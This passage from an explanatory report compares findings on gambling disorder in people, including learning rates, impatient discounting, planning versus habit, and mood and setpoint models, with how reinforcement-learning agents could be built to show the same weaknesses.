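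Designers can build directed exploration into an agent by adding a bonus for uncertainty to each option's estimated value. Suppose an agent estimates that a familiar game is worth 1 and an unfamiliar pastime is worth 0.8, with an uncertainty of 0.5 about the pastime. If the agent adds the whole uncertainty as a bonus, the pastime scores 1.3 and the agent tries it. If it adds only a fifth of the uncertainty, the pastime scores 0.9 and the agent sticks to its game, even if the pastime is worth 2.

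Similarly, a person who explores little might keep gambling because they never find out what else they would enjoy. But something else must have led them to value gambling in the first place. Low exploration could also protect people, since someone whose first visit to a casino went badly would be less likely to go back. And if compulsive gamblers seek out novelty, as some suppose, they should have explored more than the controls in this task.

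In *Computational modelling of reinforcement learning and functional neuroimaging of probabilistic reversal*, Zühlsdorff, Verdejo-Román and colleagues (2023) tested whether compulsive gamblers repeat their choices whatever the result. They studied 18 people with gambling disorder, 20 with cocaine use disorder and 18 controls. Participants chose between two images, one correct 85% of the time and the other 15%. After a participant had made 10 to 15 correct choices, the probabilities swapped without warning.

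The gamblers' learning rates did not differ from the controls', and they were slightly less inclined to choose the same image again regardless of the result. The evidence for this second difference is weak, because it was clear only with a 75% interval instead of the usual 95%, and the participants were playing for smiley faces, not money. Wiehler and colleagues and Suzuki and colleagues found no clear difference in repetition. However, Zühlsdorff and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of a card-sorting test in which people with gambling disorder kept using an outdated rule more often than controls did. That test requires people to work out a new rule, so gamblers may find it hard to change strategy even if they have no general urge to repeat actions.

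An agent designed to repeat its last action would be slow to leave the losing machine, but just as slow to return after leaving. A general tendency to repeat actions therefore doesn't explain why someone repeats gambling in particular.

### Did the difference come before the gambling?

These studies are too small to support firm conclusions. With 23 people in each group, a conventional test has an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if it is at least about 0.85 standard deviations, which psychologists would call large. So failing to find a difference in learning rates doesn't show that they are the same. Positive results from small studies also tend to overstate the size of an effect, for much the same reason that the highest of several noisy estimates is usually too high. The results on accuracy and exploration come from the same 46 men, so they don't independently confirm each other,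 and they may not apply to women.

Wiehler and Peters matched the gamblers and controls for age, education, smoking and drinking, but the gamblers averaged 15.4 on a depression questionnaire, compared with 7.6 for the controls. Depression might have made the gamblers less careful in the task.

Even a real difference could be a result of gambling. *Does the Habit Theory of Addictions Extend to Disordered Gambling?* (van Timmeren and Clark, 2026) describes an experiment by Ferrari and colleagues with 60 students who had never played slot machines. The students made 200 spins on a realistic machine in each of three sessions, about a week apart. As they gained practice, they played faster and changed their bets less often. If 600 spins can change how people play, years of play might well produce the hasty decisions seen in regular gamblers.

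Researchers studying drug addiction have the same problem, because drugs can damage the brain. Clark argues that traits shared by people with gambling disorder and people addicted to drugs are more likely to have come first, since gambling probably does little direct damage. The best candidate is impulsiveness, meaning hasty choices that neglect the consequences. Clark considers studies that follow people over time the most convincing evidence. The few that exist found that poor self-control, measured as early as age three, predicts later gambling problems. It also predicts problems with alcohol, nicotine and marijuana, so it seems to make people vulnerable to addiction in general.

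Experimenters can determine directly what causes an agent to gamble by training a thousand copies that differ in a single setting and seeing which ones gamble. Such an experiment can show that a trait is able to produce persistent gambling, but not that it does so in people.

### Impatience

One form of impulsiveness is a strong preference for rewards that come soon. Psychologists usually describe it with a *hyperbolic* discounting formula:

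V = A/(1 + kD)

Here A is the size of the reward, D is the delay, V is what the reward is worth now, and k measures impatience. A reward loses half its value after a delay of 1/k.

Suppose k is 0.2 and the delay is in days. A payment of $100 in 10 days is worth 100/3, or about $33, so the person prefers $50 now. If both payments come 30 days later, the $50 is worth 50/7, or about $7, and the $100 is worth 100/9, or about $11. The person then prefers to wait for the $100, but will change their mind as the day of the $50 payment approaches.

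An agent with a constant discount factor can't reverse its preference like this. If γ is its discount factor per day, the later payment is worth 2γ¹⁰ times as much as the earlier one, however far away the two payments are. The agent always chooses the $50 if γ is below about 0.93 and the $100 if γ is higher.

These reversals may explain why people repeatedly fail to quit. Suppose an evening at a casino brings $50 worth of fun and a bill for $100 ten days later. A month beforehand, someone with a k of 0.2 plans to stay at home. On the evening itself, the fun counts as $50 and the bill as $33, so they go. The visit is self-defeating by the standard of their earlier plan. If they expect to change their mind, they may ask the casino in advance to refuse them entry.

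Designers can give an agent the same weakness by having it learn values with two or more discount factors and then average them. If the agent gives equal weight to factors of 0.5 and 0.99 per day, it values $100 in 10 days at about $45, so it takes $50 now instead. With both payments 30 days further off, it values the $50 at about $18 and the $100 at about $33, so it prefers to wait. At that distance, the 0.5 factor reduces both payments to almost nothing, and the 0.99 factor determines the choice. William Fedus and colleagues built deep agents this way in 2019, using many discount factors to approximate a hyperbola.

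Studies have consistently found that people with gambling disorder discount delayed rewards more steeply than others, according to *Gambling Environment Exposure Increases Temporal Discounting but Improves Model-Based Control* (Wagner, Mathar and Peters, 2022). Clark mentions a study in which they were even more impatient than people dependent on cocaine. But gamblers are often in debt, and somebody with an overdue bill has a good reason to prefer $50 today to a larger sum later.

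Wagner and colleagues avoided that problem by testing the same people twice, once in a café and once in a slot machine venue, usually with other customers playing in front of them. The 30 participants were regular slot players who showed at least three signs of gambling disorder. They chose between €20 now and up to €77 later, with delays of up to 122 days, and the researchers paid out one of the choices as a gift voucher. In one analysis, k was roughly twice as high in the venue as in the café. In another, which also used response times, it was about 50% higher.

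Debt can't explain this change, since each participant's finances were much the same in both places. The increase was larger in players with more mistaken beliefs about gambling, but not in players with more severe symptoms. The study didn't include a group of non-gamblers, so the venue might make anyone more impatient. Still, the result suggests that a gambler who decides at home to stop will weigh the consequences differently once inside a casino.

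A standard agent's discount factor stays the same wherever the agent is. A designer could lower it in certain places, and the agent might then abandon its plans there. But impatience alone doesn't make the losing machine attractive, as the first section showed. The play itself must also offer something enjoyable, and the harm must come later.

### Planning and habit

Some researchers think drug use can become a habit. If compulsive gambling is also a habit, gamblers should rely less on planning than other people do. Researchers often test this with the *two-step task*. A person first chooses between two images, A and B. A leads to a yellow pair of images 70% of the time and to a green pair otherwise, while B usually leads to the green pair. The person then chooses an image from that pair and may receive a reward.

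Suppose A unexpectedly leads to the green pair, and an image there pays well. A learner that repeats whatever paid will choose A again. A planner will choose B, because B is more likely to lead to the green pair. Computer scientists call the first kind of learning *model-free* and the second *model-based*, because only the planner uses a model of what leads to what.

Wagner and colleagues expected gamblers to plan less in the slot machine venue, but the 29 who completed this task in both places seemed to plan more there, and they earned more points. The strength of the evidence depends on the analysis. An increase in planning was 4 times as likely as a decrease under a standard model of the choices, and about 170 times as likely under a model that included response times. A simpler analysis of how often people repeated their first choice showed no significant change.

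Five studies have compared gamblers with controls on this task, and van Timmeren and Clark review all of them. The first in the table is *Reduced model-based decision-making in gambling disorder* (2019), by Wyckmans and colleagues.

| People with gambling problems | Controls | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 45 | 33 | Gamblers planned less, especially after unrewarded choices |
| 15 | 17 | No significant difference |
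| 58 | 58 | Gamblers planned less, among people whose stress hormone did not rise |
| 22 | 20 | No difference in the fitted model, with or without stress |
| 31 | 29 | Gamblers planned less |

The last of these studies simulated a café and a casino in virtual reality. Both groups planned more in the virtual casino, which supports the result from the real casino and suggests that the effect isn't limited to gamblers.

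Gamblers seem to plan somewhat less than other people in this task, but van Timmeren and Clark see little support for the claim that gamblers rely more on habit. Results on the task depend heavily on how well people understand the instructions, and repeating whichever choice was last rewarded is a poor measure of habit. A better test is to make the reward unappealing and see whether the behavior continues, as experimenters have done with rats, but van Timmeren and Clark found no such study in people with gambling disorder.

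Evidence from everyday gambling is more favourable to habit. In a survey of 250 students, those who said they gambled automatically tended to gamble more over the next four weeks, even after accounting for their intentions. In ten years of betting records from more than 3,000 customers of a gambling website, features meant to interrupt play, such as pop-up messages, worked less well on the more regular gamblers. These gamblers may have been acting out of habit, but they may also have wanted to gamble more than the others.

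There is also a theoretical difficulty, because animals form habits more slowly on ratio schedules, such as a slot machine's, than on interval schedules. Van Timmeren and Clark suggest that a habit could still form because, although wins are unpredictable, the excitement or relief of playing may be a regular reward that comes with almost every bet.

Agents can use either kind of learning. A planning agent that knows the losing machine's odds can work out that each play loses ten cents, and leave without playing. A model-free agent has to discover this by losing money, and if the odds get worse, it has to lose more before it adjusts. It still stops eventually, unless some additional fault, such as Q-learning's overestimates, keeps it at the machine.

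### Craving, withdrawal and low mood

Two of the diagnostic signs, restlessness when trying to stop and gambling to relieve distress, concern how people feel when they aren't gambling. In 2002, Alex Blaszczynski and Lia Nower proposed a widely used theory with three pathways into problem gambling. People on the first pathway were fairly ordinary before they became caught up in the game's rewards. Those on the second already had emotional problems and gamble partly to escape them. Those on the third share these problems but are also highly impulsive and often antisocial.

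The second pathway is plausible, but comparisons between patients and other people can't easily confirm it. The gamblers studied by Wiehler and Peters had more depressive symptoms than the controls, as the theory would predict, but losing money and damaging relationships can also make people depressed. For many gamblers, low mood may lead to gambling, which then lowers their mood further.

A standard agent has nothing that corresponds to this. It never becomes restless when it stops gambling, and its reward for an outcome is the same however long it has gone without one. If an engineer switches the agent off for a month, its value estimates will be the same when it restarts.

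Agents can behave quite differently if they have an internal balance to maintain. Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, developed a model of this kind to explain how animals regulate things like temperature and blood sugar. Each internal variable h has a *setpoint* h*, its ideal level. The animal's *drive* measures how far it is from all its setpoints:

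D = (|h₁* − h₁|ⁿ + |h₂* − h₂|ⁿ + …)^(1/m)

The numbers n and m control how quickly the drive grows as the animal moves away from its setpoints. The reward for an outcome is the drive before it minus the drive after it.

Keramati and Gutkin did not write about gambling, but their model can describe somebody who gambles to feel better. If n is 4 and m is 2, and there is only one variable, the drive is the square of the distance from the setpoint. Suppose the setpoint is an ideal mood of 10, and an evening's gambling raises a person's mood by 2 points. For an unhappy person whose mood is 4, the drive falls from 36 to 16, so the reward is 20. For a contented person whose mood is already 9, the evening raises it to 11, so the drive stays at 1 and the reward is zero.

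Now suppose that the money lost lowers the unhappy person's mood the next morning by 3 points, from 6 to 3. The drive rises from 16 to 49, so the reward is −33. The person is worse off overall, but gambling still looks worthwhile if they discount the next morning by more than about 40%. The next evening they start at 3, and because gambling has made them more miserable, it now brings a reward of 24 instead of 20.

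In the model, a strong unmet need can also make it less rewarding to meet another need. If only one need is unmet, reducing its distance from its setpoint from 2 to 1 gives a reward of 3. If a second need is 3 away from its setpoint, the same improvement in the first gives a reward of only about 0.8. Keramati and Gutkin use this to explain why a hungry animal loses interest in sex. If gambling met a strong need of its own, that need could likewise make family, work and hobbies less rewarding, which would match the growing priority that people with gambling disorder give to gambling.

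However, the model also predicts that people avoid risk. When someone is below a setpoint, each extra unit of what they need brings less reward than the last, so a guaranteed amount is better than a gamble with the same average. In one of Keramati and Gutkin's simulations, an agent learned to prefer a place with steady food to one where the supply varied around the same average. If money were what people kept in balance, the model would predict that they stay away from casinos altogether. Gambling makes sense in this model only if it restores something else, such as mood or excitement.

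The model also needs some discounting. Without it, the rewards along any path add up to the starting drive minus the final drive, because everything in between cancels out. An agent that weighted all times equally would therefore be indifferent to a long period of high drive, as long as it eventually recovered. Keramati and Gutkin conclude that an animal has to discount the future to stay healthy. Discounting is a problem for gamblers only when it is so strong that immediate relief outweighs later losses.

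### When the setpoint moves

A fixed setpoint doesn't explain why people need larger and larger stakes. *Cocaine addiction as a homeostatic reinforcement learning disorder* (Keramati, Durand and colleagues, 2017) extends the model by letting the setpoint change. Each dose of cocaine quickly raises an internal variable, possibly the background level of dopamine, towards its setpoint. Each dose also raises the setpoint a little, and going without the drug slowly lowers it again.

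The researchers used this to explain a well-known experiment in which rats that could take cocaine for one hour a day kept their intake stable, while rats with six hours a day took more and more, eventually reaching a rate 200% above the first group's. In the model, the setpoint recovers during the 23 hours after a short session but not during the 18 hours after a long one. With six-hour sessions, it therefore rises from day to day, and the simulated rat needs more of the drug to reach it. In the simulations, intake began to escalate when sessions lasted longer than about three hours.

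If something similar happens with the excitement of gambling, it would explain two of the diagnostic signs together. Gamblers would need bigger bets to reach the higher setpoint, and they would feel restless when they stop because ordinary life, which used to be exciting enough, would fall below it. The model would also predict that long sessions with short breaks are more dangerous than the same amount of play spread out. This is speculative, because Keramati and colleagues tested their model against experiments with cocaine, and gambling involves no drug.

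The theory is weaker at explaining how gambling begins. Someone whose excitement is already at its setpoint should find a thrilling game unpleasant, because it pushes them past their ideal level. The theory therefore fits people who start gambling because they are bored or unhappy better than those who start while enjoying a night out with friends.

It also doesn't obviously explain why the sight of a casino makes people want to gamble. In the experiment by Wagner and colleagues, the 22 people with complete ratings reported clearly more craving in the slot machine venue than in the café, but their mood or excitement didn't necessarily drop when they walked in. A possible answer comes from an experiment with alcohol that Keramati and Gutkin describe. Researchers gave animals a signal before each injection of alcohol, which lowers body temperature. Over eight days, the animals learned to warm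 up at the signal, and the drop in temperature gradually disappeared. When the signal then came without alcohol, their temperature rose above normal.

A gambler's body might similarly prepare for the excitement of a casino by becoming calmer in advance, leaving a shortfall that gambling then makes up. The casino itself would then cause craving, but this idea is untested in gamblers. Alternatively, seeing the machines might directly increase wanting, as in incentive salience theory. Craving doesn't seem to explain why the gamblers were more impatient in the venue, because those whose craving rose most did not noticeably become the most impatient. But the study had so few participants that the researchers could easily have missed a link.

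Engineers can build agents that keep an internal variable near a setpoint. *Modeling long-term nutritional behaviors using deep homeostatic reinforcement learning* (2024) uses deep agents of this kind to study how eating habits develop. A similar agent could have a setpoint for excitement that rises with every bet. After a forced break, it should return to gambling and bet more than it did at first. This would show relapse and tolerance, but it would not be evidence that the agent felt anything. Holding the setpoint constant, or offering the agent another source of excitement, should remove the problem.

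Ordinary reinforcement-learning agents have nothing like this, and neither do the language models that played the slot machine. A language model can write that it feels an urge to play, but each of its games started afresh, and it had no internal level that fell between games.

### Ten ways for decisions to go wrong

In 2008, David Redish, Steve Jensen and Adam Johnson listed ten vulnerabilities in decision-making that could lead to addiction. Their list is a useful check on whether the explanations so far have left anything out. The table applies their vulnerabilities to gambling and to artificial agents, using this report's examples.

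| Vulnerability | Possible form in gambling | Counterpart in an artificial agent |
|---|---|---|
| Departure from internal balance | Low mood that gambling relieves | Only in agents with an internal balance |
| Shifted setpoint | A need for bigger stakes | Only in agents whose setpoint can move |
| Signals that imitate reward | Celebrations of losing spins | A faulty "win" counter |
| Overvaluation in planning | Expecting a jackpot to clear all debts | A wrong model of the game |
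| Faulty search of possible outcomes | Picturing wins more readily than losses | A planner that simulates an unrepresentative set of outcomes |
| Misclassified situations | Treating losses as exceptions | An agent that sorts wins and losses separately |
| Overvaluation in habits | Pressing the button because of past wins | Q-learning's overestimates |
| Imbalance between planning and habit | Weaker planning in the two-step task | An agent that relies on stored values |
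| Overly steep discounting | Giving too little weight to later debts | A low discount factor, or hyperbolic discounting |
| Altered learning rates | Learning more from wins than from losses | Separate learning rates for good and bad surprises |

The faulty search is the only item largely missing from earlier explanations. A planner usually can't consider every possible future, so it imagines a few and judges an action by those. At the losing machine, the average imagined result is positive if the planner wins more than a third of the plays it imagines. A gambler who knows that the true figure is 30%, but imagines winning 40% of the time, will expect to gain 20 cents a play. This could help explain why some people keep gambling even though they can state the odds correctly. An engineer can prevent the same mistake in an agent by making it simulate outcomes at their true frequencies.

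The list leaves out some of what researchers have found in gamblers, including low exploration and a tendency to learn the right values but make little use of them. Loss chasing is also hard to place, because none of the ten vulnerabilities by itself gives a person a target that depends on how much they have already lost. These omissions may be because Redish and colleagues wrote the list for addiction in general.
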